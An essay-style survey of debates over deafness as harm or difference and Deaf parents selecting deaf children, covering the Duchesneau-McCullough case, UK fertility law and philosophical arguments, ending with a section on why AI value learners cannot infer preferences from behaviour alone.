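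This is convincing for the worker with the laser, where several reasons apply, but almost none of them apply to the newborn. Non-interference is also a weak reason on its own. Parents interfere with babies' bodies all the time, by having them vaccinated or having a cleft palate repaired, and we approve because the child benefits. To know which kinds of interference are justified, we need to know what is good for a child, and the two sides disagree about that.

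Barnes had given a different answer in 2009, when she argued that parents have a duty to protect a child from serious *local* harm, even if other benefits might outweigh it. On this view, parents who skip a polio vaccine because disabled people can be happy are still negligent. But she made an exception for some disabilities, with deafness as her main example, and said that parents in an accepting society would have no duty to prevent them. The Deaf couple live in such a society, so this answer doesn't explain why they should refuse the surgeon's offer.

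### The reverse case

Barnes also described the opposite case, in which Daisy is disabled and Cara has her treated so that she grows up without the disability. Otarmeni has done something close to this for a few deaf babies.

Most people think that Cara does something good here and something bad in the original case. *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality* states a general principle that can explain both reactions: if we can remove an obstacle to someone's wellbeing, we have a reason to do it, and it is often wrong to create one. If deafness is such an obstacle, deafening the baby is wrong and giving it hearing is right. A principle of non-interference doesn't distinguish the cases, because both procedures drastically alter the child. Andrić and Wündisch report that Barnes accepts this and thinks Cara acts wrongly both times.

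She doesn't think everyone who shares her view of disability has to agree. A supporter might say that disabling a child is riskier, since a disabled child is more likely to end up unhappy. Andrić and Wündisch argue that this fails whatever the source of the risk. If the risk comes from injustice, it disappears in a just society, and the two cases should then seem equally bad. If it would remain in a just society, disability itself makes unhappiness more likely, and it is hard to call disability neutral. Someone could reply that disabled people's lives vary more, with extra misery for some and extra happiness for others, so the average is the same. Andrić and Wündisch find this far-fetched without an explanation of where the extra happiness would come from.

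Kahane and Savulescu suggested another difference, which is that hearing people have more options. A deaf person cannot listen to classical music, but a hearing person can learn to sign, and could even have their hearing removed. Barnes called this uninformed because it ignores the experiences that scholars of Deaf gain describe. She also denied that having more options makes a life better, since Ebenezer Scrooge has more options than his clerk Bob Cratchit, but nobody thinks Scrooge has the better life.

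Scrooge shows that options don't guarantee happiness, but they matter more when parents choose for a newborn, because nobody knows what the child will like. A hearing child of Deaf parents can grow up signing and later decide how much time to spend among hearing people. A deafened child would have much less choice about this, even in a friendly society. This is a reason to turn down the surgeon, and people can accept it without thinking that Deaf adults who are happy with their lives have made a mistake. But anyone who accepts it concedes something to the bad-difference view, because it implies that hearing is a modest advantage for a newborn.

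Barnes could still ask why anyone should trust the reaction to these cases. Kahane and Savulescu pointed out that philosophers often reject a theory because it has an appalling consequence, such as permitting people to torture infants for fun. Barnes replied that disability is different because people have repeatedly dismissed what minorities said about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and have been wrong and done harm. The oralists' confidence about signing is another example. This history gives hearing people a strong reason to doubt their feeling that deaf lives must be sad, but a weaker reason to doubt that deafening a baby is wrong. Barnes and many other disability advocates also think it is wrong, and disagree with Kahane and Savulescu only about why.

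### How deaf people rate their own lives

Hearing people often expect deaf people to be unhappier than deaf people say they are. Barnes cites evidence that non-disabled people in general are very bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. The surveys that Harlan Lane cited suggest a similar gap for deafness, since most of the Deaf people who answered would refuse an implant or did not consider themselves handicapped. Some hearing parents, by contrast, despaired when they learned that their baby was deaf. The attitudes clearly differ, although they were not rated on a common scale and someone can refuse an implant without being happy.

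Part of the explanation may be that when hearing people think about deafness, they tend to imagine *going* deaf. *Can It Be a Good Thing to Be Deaf?* agrees that this is normally bad, but points out that it doesn't follow that being deaf from birth is bad. People born deaf have learned other ways of doing things since infancy, so they don't live like hearing people who suddenly can't hear.

Deaf people's ratings could be too high. Surveys repeatedly find that most people think they are cleverer and better-looking than average, and the same paper suggests that people may be especially prone to fool themselves about their bodies. Barnes accepts that disabled people can be mistaken about their own lives. She claims only that their reports are better evidence than the guesses of people who have never been disabled, which seems right.

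Average income, schooling and mental health are a limited guide to whether deafness is a harm, because "deaf people" includes groups with very different lives. Barnes acknowledges that disabled people in general are more likely to be poor, unemployed and isolated, and Neil Levy cited similar outcomes for deaf people.

Most people with hearing loss lost their hearing late in life. An average across all of them would mainly describe older people, many of them still coping with the loss, and would provide very little information about someone who had signed since birth.

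Others grew up without full access to any language, and many left school reading as badly as Conrad's pupils did. Poor reading makes it harder to get qualifications and well-paid work. A deaf adult who earns little for this reason does so because of years of bad teaching and limited access to language, though a hearing child in the same family would not have faced that risk.

Deaf people who signed from birth provide the closest evidence of what deafness does on its own, because they did not miss out on a first language. But they still live mostly among people who can't sign, so if they turned out to be more depressed or poorer than hearing people from similar families, the cause could be deafness or other people's behaviour. If they did just as well despite the barriers they face, that would be strong evidence that deafness is only a difference.

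We cannot assume that the findings on depression among young people with implants apply to early signers, because many of those young people grew up with speech alone. Their difficulties may come from struggling to follow hearing classmates, having no deaf friends, or something else that early signers would not share.

### Sour grapes

Even if many Deaf people are content, a sceptic can say that they have made the best of a bad situation. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, discussed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. His new preference spares him frustration, but it isn't evidence of how the grapes taste.

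The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies a similar idea to women who grow up with little food or schooling and say they are satisfied. She argues that a government should ask whether these women can do certain things that every human life needs, rather than take their satisfaction as proof that all is well. Her list includes being able to use the senses, so a deaf person's contentment could look suspect from the start.

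Barnes objects that calling this preference adaptive assumes what the sceptic has to prove, that deafness is bad. A preference is adaptive when someone has adjusted to something bad. If deafness isn't bad, a Deaf woman who is happy to be deaf hasn't adjusted to a misfortune, any more than a tall woman who is happy to be tall has. Barnes adds that in the standard examples of adaptive preferences, someone has abused or oppressed the contented person, whereas a disability is part of how someone is.

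The charge of circularity works well against anyone who starts from a list that already includes hearing, but less well against Elster. The fox's preference is suspect because of how he formed it, and we can see this without first finding out whether the grapes are sweet. It is suspect even though nobody wronged him. Many deaf people have been wronged in the way Barnes means, and for the isolated children Gary Kerridge described, attachment to Deaf life may well be partly a response to rejection.

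If deaf adults reject hearing only because they can't have it, many should change their minds when it is offered. Cochlear implants provide a rough test of this, and according to the National Association of the Deaf, most deaf adults have declined them. But refusing an implant doesn't show whether the same person would refuse normal hearing.

If a preference is worthless whenever people formed it without a real alternative, then a hearing person's wish to go on hearing is worthless too. Hearing people have never had the chance to grow up deaf in a signing family, and most have never considered it. They love music and easy conversation because that is the life they had. By this test, we could learn nothing from the preferences of either deaf or hearing people about whether deafness is a harm.

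A more sensible conclusion is that sceptics need evidence about particular people, and that contentment alone is not evidence either way. Bitterness towards hearing people, or a change of mind once better options appear, would suggest sour grapes. That explanation is unlikely for someone who has worked and made friends among hearing people and still prefers the company of signers.

### People who have lived both ways

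The comparison that matters is between being born deaf and being born hearing. *Can It Be a Good Thing to Be Deaf?* explains that nobody can judge this from experience, because nobody can be born both ways. This rules out the kind of test John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century for comparing pleasures, which was to ask people who have experienced both.

People who go deaf know what hearing is like, but for them deafness begins as a loss, and they can't say how it feels to have always been deaf. Their views of deafness differ widely. The anonymous writer deafened at 47 grieved, while Thomas Fox, who went deaf at ten, was delighted with his new life at a deaf school. Their ages and the welcome each received probably explain some of the difference.

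Some people who were born deaf try an implant and give it up because they prefer being deaf. But their brains had already adapted to life without sound, so the hearing they rejected was different from the hearing other people grow up with. Others are delighted with their implants. But people who were unhappy about being deaf had more reason to accept the risks of an operation, so they are probably over-represented among those who had one. The 2007 paper concludes that neither group's experience can settle whether deafness is a harm or only a difference.

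Gene therapy will let some people compare deafness with hearing that is much closer to normal than an implant provides, though the comparison will still be imperfect. Some of the children in Regeneron's trial were old enough to remember being deaf. If someone treated in their teens gains normal hearing, they will still have learned speech late. A baby treated at ten months will avoid that delay but won't remember being deaf.

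Many hearing children of Deaf parents grow up signing at home and speaking at school. They can say whether life among signers, which is much of what Deaf people value, seems richer or narrower than life among hearing people, but not what it is like to depend on a signing community.

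## May deaf parents choose to have a deaf child?

In March 2002 *The Washington Post Magazine* published an article about Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, a Deaf couple from Maryland who used a deaf sperm donor because they wanted a deaf baby. Newspapers in several countries picked up the story. Philosophers still argue about the case, and it helped to change British law.

### Duchesneau and McCullough

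The couple first asked a sperm bank for a deaf donor, but learned that congenital deafness was "precisely the sort of condition" that rules a donor out, according to *Lesbian couple create a child who is deaf like them* (Spriggs, 2002). They then asked a deaf friend from a family with five generations of deafness. He became the biological father of their son, Gauvin, and of Gauvin's older sister, Jehanne, who is also deaf. The couple used no genetic test, so choosing this donor raised the odds of a deaf child without guaranteeing one.

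Both women were born deaf and worked in mental health. Duchesneau went to a school without sign language, where she felt a "numbing isolation", and grew up thinking she was flawed. McCullough had deaf parents and signed at home, but she attended a hearing high school with an interpreter and found teenage conversation impossible through one. Both later studied at Gallaudet, where Duchesneau took sign lessons and for the first time didn't have to explain herself. They wanted their children to share that life. According to *Selecting for Disability* (Dorfman, 2024), they also thought they would connect better with a deaf child and be better parents to one. They said a hearing baby would be a blessing and a deaf baby "a special blessing".

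The women compared their wish to wanting a girl. Girls face discrimination too, and one of the women added that black people have harder lives. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks parents shouldn't have a child who will meet prejudice, but not to someone who thinks, as Camporesi (2010) does in *Choosing Deafness with Preimplantation Genetic Diagnosis*, that hearing is useful in itself.

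Most of the reaction was hostile. Fox News' *Victims from Birth* described the children as victims, but also warned that outrage over the case could lead to bad laws restricting parents. The president of the Family Research Council, a conservative group, called the couple "incredibly selfish" and also complained about the children growing up in a homosexual household. Nancy Rarus of the National Association of the Deaf said she couldn't understand why anybody would want to bring a disabled child into the world. Brian Rope, who led an Australian deafness organisation, was more sympathetic. He said that lots of deaf parents would like a deaf child but that most take what they get. In *Deafness, culture, and choice*, the philosopher Neil Levy, whose argument about implants appeared earlier, wrote that such parents deserved compassion rather than condemnation.

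More than twenty years later, Dorfman describes the family as living a happy and full life in Washington's large Deaf community. Their happiness is evidence against the idea that the children were victims from birth, but it can't show whether other children would do as well.

### How many deaf people want a deaf child?

Deaf people may be content to have a deaf child, hope for one, or be willing to take steps to get one. Surveys give very different figures for each.

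Emery, Middleton and Turner (2010) report in *Whose Deaf Genes Are They Anyway?* that the vast majority of Deaf parents do not mind whether their children are deaf or hearing, and that most are very concerned that anyone can choose at all.

Only a minority of deaf people surveyed have said they would prefer a deaf child. At the 1997 conference in England where Anna Middleton handed out questionnaires, 13 of the 87 deaf delegates (15%) said they would prefer deaf children. The conference was about Deaf culture, which probably raised the number. Middleton and colleagues cite a similar result from the United States, where 14 of 74 deaf and hard of hearing college students (19%) said the same. Emery and colleagues put the figure at 6% in their later research.

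Willingness to select is rarer still. For Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (2001), in *Prenatal Diagnosis for Inherited Deafness*, 644 deaf people across Britain completed a questionnaire, and 132 of them said they would consider a test for deafness during pregnancy. Here is what those 132 people wanted:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Did not mind whether the child was deaf or hearing | 73 |
| Preferred a hearing child | 48 |
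| Preferred a deaf child | 11 |
| Would consider abortion if the fetus was deaf | 8 |
| Would consider abortion if the fetus was hearing | 3 |

Most people interested in the test wanted it to help them prepare, for example for the child's language needs. Only 3 of the 644 deaf participants, less than half of one percent, preferred deaf children and said they would consider aborting a hearing fetus. The paper's summary gives this as 2% of deaf participants, but that is a share of the 132 who were interested in testing. Hearing people with a deaf parent or child were much more willing to select, with 41 of 527 (about 8%) saying they would consider aborting a deaf fetus.

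These numbers are rough. Researchers sent most of the questionnaires in magazines for deaf people, and only 14% of those came back. People were also answering about a hypothetical pregnancy. Middleton and colleagues suspected that some who preferred a deaf child would be content with a hearing one in practice. They also suspected that couples might be more open to choosing an embryo than to ending a pregnancy.

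Choosing an embryo requires in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. After a few days, they can test the embryos for a particular mutation and transfer only those the parents want, which is called preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). The process is demanding and often fails, so few people would go through it solely to have a deaf child.

Writers often cite a survey of American clinics by Susannah Baruch and colleagues as evidence that some couples use PGD to select for deafness. In *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?*, the philosopher Jacqueline Mae Wallis quotes the survey's finding that 3% of "IVF–PGD clinics" had provided PGD to couples who sought to select an embryo for a disability. Emery and colleagues mistakenly describe the 3% as a share of the people who used PGD, which would be many more cases. Camporesi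 gives the number of clinics surveyed as 190, so at most six had done this. The survey asked about disability in general, and Wallis points out that it counted couples who sought such a selection, not deaf embryos that a doctor transferred.

Baruch and her colleagues thought Deaf couples were probably among those who had asked, but nobody knows how many there were. Dorfman found very little evidence that parents use IVF to select for disability, and traced the public debate almost entirely to Duchesneau and McCullough, who never tested an embryo.

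Couples who wanted to select for deafness during pregnancy would also need a doctor willing to help, unless they hid their reasons. *Deaf by design* describes a survey of 2,906 geneticists in 36 countries. More than a third of those in the United States, Italy, Russia, Cuba and Israel would test a fetus for a deaf couple who wanted a deaf child, but only 1% in France and none in Norway would.

Parents use genetic tests far more often to avoid having a deaf child than to have one. Many companies offer to test prospective parents for mutations they might pass on. Of 23 such tests, 18 included GJB2, the gene most often responsible for inherited deafness, according to *Views of healthcare professionals on the inclusion of genes associated with non-syndromic hearing loss* (Freeman, Delatycki and colleagues, 2023).

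### The British law of 2008

In 2007 the British government proposed a new law on fertility treatment. Under one clause, clinics would have to choose embryos with no known genetic abnormality over embryos known to have one, if the abnormality carried a significant risk of "a serious physical or mental disability" or serious illness. The same rule applied to sperm and egg donors.

The clause didn't mention deafness, but one supporter, Baroness Deech, who had chaired the authority that licenses British fertility clinics, told the House of Lords that it would prevent the deliberate choice of an embryo likely to be deaf. In its explanatory notes, the government said that people outside Britain had reportedly chosen deaf donors to have a deaf child. Most readers took this to mean Duchesneau and McCullough.

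The blog Grumpy Old Deafies alerted Deaf people to the clause in November 2007. Campaigners set up a website, Stop Eugenics, and marched in London. The press mostly reported that they were demanding a right to deaf babies. CBC Network's *Wanted another deaf child* (2008), a blog post critical of reproductive technology, discusses Garfield and Lichy, a deaf couple who already had a deaf daughter. They thought they might need IVF to have a second child, and the bill would have stopped them from preferring a deaf embryo.

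Many campaigners also complained that the government had made little effort to consult Deaf people and was about to put into law the idea that their genes were abnormal. The bill also took away a choice, since a deaf couple who had their embryos tested only to be prepared would have to use a hearing embryo if they had one. Wellcome Genome Campus' *Legislation, Deafness and Reproductive Rights* (2008) argued that the issue was "not designer babies, but reproductive liberty", because such a couple would only be asking to use one of their own embryos, without altering it.

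After meeting campaigners, the Department of Health removed the reference to deaf donors from the notes. The clause itself became law in November 2008. It doesn't define "serious", so whether it covers deafness depends on interpretation. Doctors would probably say it does. When Freeman and colleagues surveyed 386 clinicians in Australia and New Zealand, a clear majority agreed that moderate to profound deafness is a serious disability, and 9% disagreed.

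The rule is narrower than some accounts suggest. A clinic may use a deaf embryo if there is no hearing one to choose instead, although CBC Network wrote that the rule meant "no deaf children". Nobody has to test for deafness. The rule is a condition of clinics' licences, so it doesn't apply to a couple who ask a deaf friend for sperm and conceive at home.

British law treats hearing and deaf couples differently, because clinics may test embryos to avoid deafness but not to select for it. The Australian state of Victoria had a similar policy. In 2002 it let a clinic test embryos for a couple who wanted to avoid a one-in-four chance of having a deaf baby, and said it would refuse a couple who hoped for one. David Wasserman and Adrienne Asch, two American scholars quoted by Wallis, think doctors who are willing to select hearing children should also be willing to select deaf ones. In *Are attempts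 to have impaired children justifiable?*, Anstey would also treat the couples alike, but by forbidding both kinds of selection. Many Deaf people might welcome that, since many object to parents using these tests to have hearing children, according to *Deaf Community and Genetics* (2013).

Equal treatment is fair if deafness is only a difference, but if it is a disadvantage, a government may have a reason to allow selection against it and forbid selection for it. The British government gave such a reason in August 2008 when it rejected a petition to drop the clause, saying that avoiding these embryos was "in the best interests of the child".

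### Which child?

Suppose a Deaf couple have two embryos, one that would become a deaf girl and one that would become a hearing boy. They choose the first and name their daughter Anna. If they had chosen the other embryo, they would have had a hearing son, and Anna would never have existed. So it is hard to see how the choice harmed her, or how a law requiring the other choice could have been in her interests.

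The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the *non-identity problem*. As a defence of the parents, it goes like this:

1. If the parents had chosen differently, they would have had a different child.
2. A choice harms a child only if it leaves that child worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
3. The deaf child has a life worth living, so the choice did not leave the child worse off than never existing.
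4. A choice that harms nobody is not wrong.

The claim about identity applies to choosing a donor as well as to choosing an embryo. If Duchesneau had used a hearing donor, she would have had a different child rather than a hearing Gauvin. Almost nobody disputes that deaf people's lives are worth living.

The definition of harm is more open to doubt. In *Reasons and Reproduction*, McMahan and Savulescu (2023) discuss someone whose life would be nothing but misery. Creating that person seems terrible for them, even though we can't say they would have been better off if they had never existed. This case may show that the definition is wrong, but it doesn't help critics of the Deaf couple, because Anna's life is good.

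The last step of this argument is weak. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, health officials in England advised people returning from affected areas to wait three months before conceiving, because the virus can damage a fetus's brain. A couple who waited would conceive a different child, so the delay wouldn't make any particular child better off, but the advice was clearly sensible. If only harm to a particular child mattered, parents would also have no reason to avoid choosing an embryo with a severe illness, as long as the child's life would be at least barely worth living. The philosopher Joseph Stramondo calls this "an incredibly low bar".

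The non-identity argument therefore shows that a deaf child is not a victim of the selection. This is enough to refute the British government's stated reason, but it doesn't show that the selection is right. McMahan and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument that deafness is normally a disadvantage, and say that selecting a deaf embryo is then best understood as "a victimless wrong".

### The child with the best prospects

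Julian Savulescu has argued for many years that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best chance of the best life. In 2009 he and Guy Kahane argued that parents have a significant moral reason to do this, though other reasons can outweigh it. The reason applies even if choosing another child would harm no one, so if Anna's life is likely to be good and her possible brother's even better, the parents have a reason to choose him.

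It follows that they should choose the hearing embryo only if a hearing child would probably have a better life. Savulescu and Kahane accept this and say that the answer depends on the wellbeing each child can expect. Robert Sparrow, who had objected to public funding for research on a "bionic ear", argues that Deaf parents may be much better parents to a child who belongs fully to their culture. If that were true and the effect were large enough, Savulescu's principle would imply that some Deaf couples should select a deaf child.

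It could be true of some couples, but there is reason to doubt it of most. *Deaf by design* notes that most children of deaf couples can hear, so Deaf parents have plenty of experience raising hearing children, and many, like Ted Supalla, sign with them. A hearing child also keeps more options if the parents guess wrong about what the child will like. The principle probably gives most Deaf couples a modest reason to prefer the hearing embryo.

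Parents can have a modest reason to choose the child with the best prospects without having a duty to do so. If they had a duty, a healthy couple would have to go through IVF whenever a test could find an embryo with slightly better prospects, and few people think that. Wasserman and Asch reply that parents deciding whom to raise need not be trying to improve the world. This goes too far, since it would also excuse a couple who ignored the advice about Zika for no good reason. But a couple's wish to share a language and a way of life with their child is a good reason, and it could outweigh a small difference in expected wellbeing.

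Savulescu also thinks the law should leave the choice to the couple, even if they choose wrongly. In *Deaf lesbians, "designer disability" and the future of medicine* (2002), he asked whether there might be good reasons for granting requests like theirs. McMahan and Savulescu argue that the law should allow it because the moral reason against selecting a deaf embryo rests on a comparison with a child who will never exist, not on harm to the child who is born. Governments normally restrict people's freedom in order to protect someone, and in this case there is no one to protect.

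Camporesi disagrees, arguing that the state may intervene because parents who choose deafness are a "direct danger" to future children. But the selection can't endanger a child who would not exist without it. The state would need another ground, such as the cost of interpreters and special schooling. So few couples ask to select for deafness that this cost would be tiny, and governments don't usually forbid people to have children who will be expensive to educate.

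Even without a clinic, people already make choices that raise their chance of having a deaf child. Many Deaf people marry each other, and Alexander Graham Bell considered banning some of these marriages because they could produce deaf children. A Deaf woman who marries a man from a family like the donor's may be as likely to have a deaf child as Duchesneau was. She probably marries him for love, not for his genes, so her motive is different. But an objection based on the child's prospects applies equally to her, and hardly anyone now thinks she does wrong.

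### An open future

The American bioethicist Dena Davis argued in 1997 that trying to conceive a deaf child is wrong because it deliberately limits what the child will be able to do. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an *open future*, which means that parents should not close off important options before the child is old enough to choose. Davis thought that deaf people's options are narrower partly because of discrimination and partly because of their bodies.

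Davis can accept that deaf people are as happy as anyone else, because a child may have an excellent life despite having had few lives to choose from. Sparrow similarly distinguishes giving children the best life from giving them the widest range of opportunities, and thinks this distinction helps explain why a Deaf couple might reasonably wish for a deaf child.

A common reply is that every upbringing closes options. Parents choose a child's religion, first language and school without asking, and a child who grows up on a remote farm is unlikely to become a ballet dancer. This is a good reply to Camporesi, who wants parents to be fairly neutral between different ideas of a good life. Most parents aren't, and few of us think they wrong their children by taking them to church. But a person can leave the church or the farm at twenty, while a deaf person who wants to hear at that age has missed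 the years when spoken language comes easily and may have no treatment that works well.

Camporesi's better argument is that Deaf parents can include a child in their world without excluding the child from the hearing world. A hearing child can sign at home and speak at school, so parents can pass on a sign language without having a deaf child. A deaf child can learn to sign and write, but will find speech difficult or impossible.

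Deaf parents may want to pass on more than the language. Wallis cites research on hearing children of Deaf adults to argue that these children belong to Deaf culture only imperfectly. The parents will also struggle to talk to the child's hearing friends and those friends' parents, and parents and child will have experiences they can't easily share. These are real losses, mostly to the parents. Immigrants often have similar trouble when their children grow up in a language the parents speak badly, and we don't usually conclude that the children should learn fewer languages.

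So a hearing child of Deaf parents would probably have a more open future than a deaf one, but it doesn't follow that the parents violate the deaf child's right to an open future. Anna never had a hearing future for her parents to take away. Davis could answer that it is wrong to create a child whose right will go unfulfilled from birth. But in some deaf couples, both partners carry two copies of the same recessive mutation, so every child they conceive together will be deaf. If creating a deaf child violated the child's right, it would be wrong for these couples to conceive any children together. Early eugenicists believed something like that, and Davis's supporters would surely reject it.

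They could say instead that the parents do wrong only when they could have had a hearing child. Then the objection no longer concerns Anna's rights. It is now that the parents should have had the child with more options, which is much like Savulescu's principle with options in place of wellbeing.

### Selection as a mere difference

In a paper published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, Wallis, who is hearing, uses Elizabeth Barnes's view that disability is a mere difference to argue that selecting for deafness is sometimes permissible. She thinks the usual objections, that selection harms the child, restricts the child's life or makes the world worse, all assume rather than prove that being deaf is bad for someone.

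Barnes exempts deafness from her rule against letting a child suffer serious local harm, and Wallis builds on that exception. Wallis argues that parents in an accepting and accommodating society might have no obligation to choose a hearing embryo. She adds that Deaf parents know better than anyone else what a deaf child's life with them would be like.

Her modest conclusion concerns a child who has Deaf parents, learns to sign from birth, grows up among other signers and lives in a society that accommodates deaf people. Present societies only partly meet the last condition. Her argument would not support a hearing couple who liked the idea of a deaf child but couldn't sign. She also concedes that a deaf embryo may be a riskier choice.

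Some objections to choosing a deaf child don't assume that deafness is bad overall. Someone can think that deaf and hearing lives go equally well on average and still prefer to leave a child more options. Wallis replies that having more options makes people happier only up to a point, and that too many can be overwhelming. This is reasonable for choices between consumer products, but less convincing when the option is being able to learn to speak.

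But Wallis could give up the claim that deafness is neutral and keep her conclusion. If hearing is only a modest advantage for a child of Deaf parents, and the child will not be worse off than he or she would otherwise have been, the parents may choose the deaf embryo to have a closer family. They would be choosing a slightly less advantaged child, as parents do when they have a baby in a poor year instead of waiting for a better one.

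### Selecting, refusing treatment and deafening

McMahan and Savulescu compare three ways parents might deliberately end up with a deaf child: selecting a deaf embryo or donor, refusing treatment for a child who is already deaf, or deafening a child who could have heard. Defenders and critics often switch between these cases as if the same arguments applied to each.

| | Selecting a deaf embryo or donor | Refusing treatment | Deafening a hearing child |
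|---|---|---|---|
| Could this child have been hearing? | No | Yes, as far as the treatment works | Yes |
| Does non-identity help the parents? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the duty to select the best child apply? | Yes | No, because the child already exists | No, for the same reason |
| Does the open-future argument apply to this child? | No, or only weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Can the parents appeal to a right to refuse medical intervention? | No | Yes | No |

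Editing a hearing embryo's genes to make it deaf is in the same moral category as deafening someone, if the same person would have developed from the embryo either way. McMahan and Savulescu think it is reasonable to assume this when the change affects only hearing, though they admit that they can't prove it.

McMahan and Savulescu hold that we have a reason to create better-off people, but a stronger reason not to make a particular person worse off. If only the stronger reason existed, there would be nothing wrong with creating a miserable child. If both reasons were equally strong, selecting a deaf embryo would be as bad as deafening a baby. Most people reject both conclusions. McMahan and Savulescu would therefore allow parents to select a deaf embryo but make it illegal to deafen a child. They place refusing an implant between the two, because the parents let the child stay deaf but did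 not cause the deafness.

Someone who accepts this can defend Duchesneau and McCullough's choice of donor without defending Deaf parents who turn down gene therapy. The therapy could give hearing to a baby who already exists, so the parents can't say that the alternative was a different child. They need other arguments, such as the value of a shared Deaf life, the risks of the treatment and their right to make medical decisions.

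Duchesneau and McCullough also made a decision of this kind when they declined the hearing aid that a doctor had advised to give Gauvin a head start on spoken English. They said he could have one later if he wanted it. A hearing aid needs no surgery, and a child can take it off. Gauvin was signing with his parents, so he wasn't at risk of growing up without a language. Nobody knows how much the aid would have helped, but he was the one who stood to lose by waiting, which makes this decision harder to defend than the choice of donor.

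## Why can a value learner not tell a mistake from a value by watching behaviour?

Critics of Duchesneau and McCullough thought that choosing a deaf sperm donor was a terrible mistake, while the couple said they were acting on something they cared about. An AI system meant to help people get what they value would have to decide which view was right. A theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) implies that the system could not decide this from the couple's behaviour alone, even if it watched everything they did.

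### Wants, planners and policies

Programs that learn what people want usually infer it from their choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires an assumption about how well people pursue their aims, usually that they pick the best option available, apart from random slips. Economists have long inferred preferences in much the same way, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer which routes travellers prefer, and so improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Assuming that drivers choose well probably does little harm, because most know roughly what they want from a route.

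But many human mistakes are systematic. Someone who always underestimates how long a journey takes will often be late, and a program that assumes people choose well will infer that this person enjoys being late.

To allow for such mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two components. The *reward function*, R, gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions. It contains the person's good sense along with all their biases and false beliefs. Together they produce the person's *policy*, π, which is what he or she would do in every situation:

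p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and trying to work out the first one. It could be any number, as long as the second makes up the difference.

The theorem also applies to people. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. Such a planner always exists because it can ignore R and always produce π. Whatever a person does, an observer can therefore attribute any wants to them, provided the observer also adopts a suitable account of how they go wrong.

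Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that a system with no further assumptions can never rule out a very bad outcome. Whatever it does, its actions are at least half as bad as the worst possible ones under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Four explanations of one choice

Suppose a Deaf couple can choose a deaf donor or a hearing one, and they choose the deaf one. Here are four explanations, each of which predicts exactly that:

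| Planner | What the couple value | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A deaf child | They pick the donor who best serves what they value |
| Reversed | A hearing child | They pick the donor who *worst* serves what they value |
| Indifferent | Nothing that depends on the donor | They pick the deaf donor whatever they value |
| Misinformed | A close family | They pick the donor they think will bring one, but wrongly believe that a hearing child would grow distant |

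A system designed to help the couple would act very differently depending on which explanation it adopted. If it inferred that they had a sound planner, it would help them find a deaf donor, but if it inferred a reversed planner, it would steer them towards a hearing one. If it inferred that they were indifferent, it might suggest whichever donor was cheaper. If it inferred that they were misinformed, it might introduce them to hearing adults who grew up happily with Deaf parents.

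We reject the reversed planner because we already assume that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want. The couple's choice gives us no reason to reject it, since the reversed planner and the sound planner predict that choice equally well.

That assumption doesn't rule out the misinformed planner, since competent people often have false beliefs. Duchesneau and McCullough thought they would connect better with a deaf child. If they were right, wanting closeness was reason enough for their choice. If they were wrong, the choice may have been a mistake, unless they also valued having a deaf child for its own sake.

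Asking the couple doesn't get around the theorem, because what people say is also behaviour. Armstrong's later essay *Learning human preferences* (2020) gives the example of a dishonest politician, whose speeches nobody should take as a literal account of the politician's views. To learn from what people say, a system needs some idea of when they are honest and when they understand themselves.

### Would more observation help?

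Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. So the difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of data.

One sensible test is to give the couple better information and see whether they change their minds. If they do, most of us would conclude that they had been misinformed, but we would be assuming that people drop false beliefs when they see good evidence. If they still want a deaf child, they may value having one, or they may be too stubborn to accept what they have learned.

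In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes pay off, like slot machines, and learns from the results. Some users misperceive the results at a fixed rate. For example, if an option pays off half the time and a user fails to notice one payoff in five, that user behaves exactly like someone with accurate perception whose option pays off 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that nobody who sees only the choices can tell these two users apart. An observer who starts out considering the two equally likely will still do so however long they watch, and programs the researchers trained to spot biased users did no better than chance.

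Interfering worked better for users with confirmation bias, who discount bad news about an option they already believe in. When the researchers made an option fail repeatedly in simulations, unbiased users gave up on it and biased ones kept choosing it. Between 16 and 27 rounds were enough to tell most biased users from unbiased ones. The same test gives no information about users who miss a fixed share of payoffs but never mistake a failure for a payoff.

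The test also depends on knowing that everyone in the model wants payoffs. A user who liked the failing option would look biased. Similarly, if a Deaf couple read about happy hearing children of Deaf parents and still want a deaf child, that is a sign of bias only if a happy child is all they want.

Watching for longer may help if people learn from their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models people who choose badly at first and improve with practice. If their losses from bad choices become small enough on average, an observer can work out which option they like best, though not in general how much they value the others. But this takes many choices with clear results, and people choose very few sperm donors in a lifetime. Duchesneau and McCullough had two children using sperm from the same deaf friend, which we would expect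 whether they valued having a deaf child or had held on to a false belief.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Many explanations fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out.

By this measure, some useless explanations do very well. The program for the indifferent planner needs only a description of what the person does and an instruction to do it regardless of their wants, which implies that nothing matters to them. Another short program gives the person a single want, to do exactly what they do, which implies that they never make a mistake. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and these two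 are barely longer.

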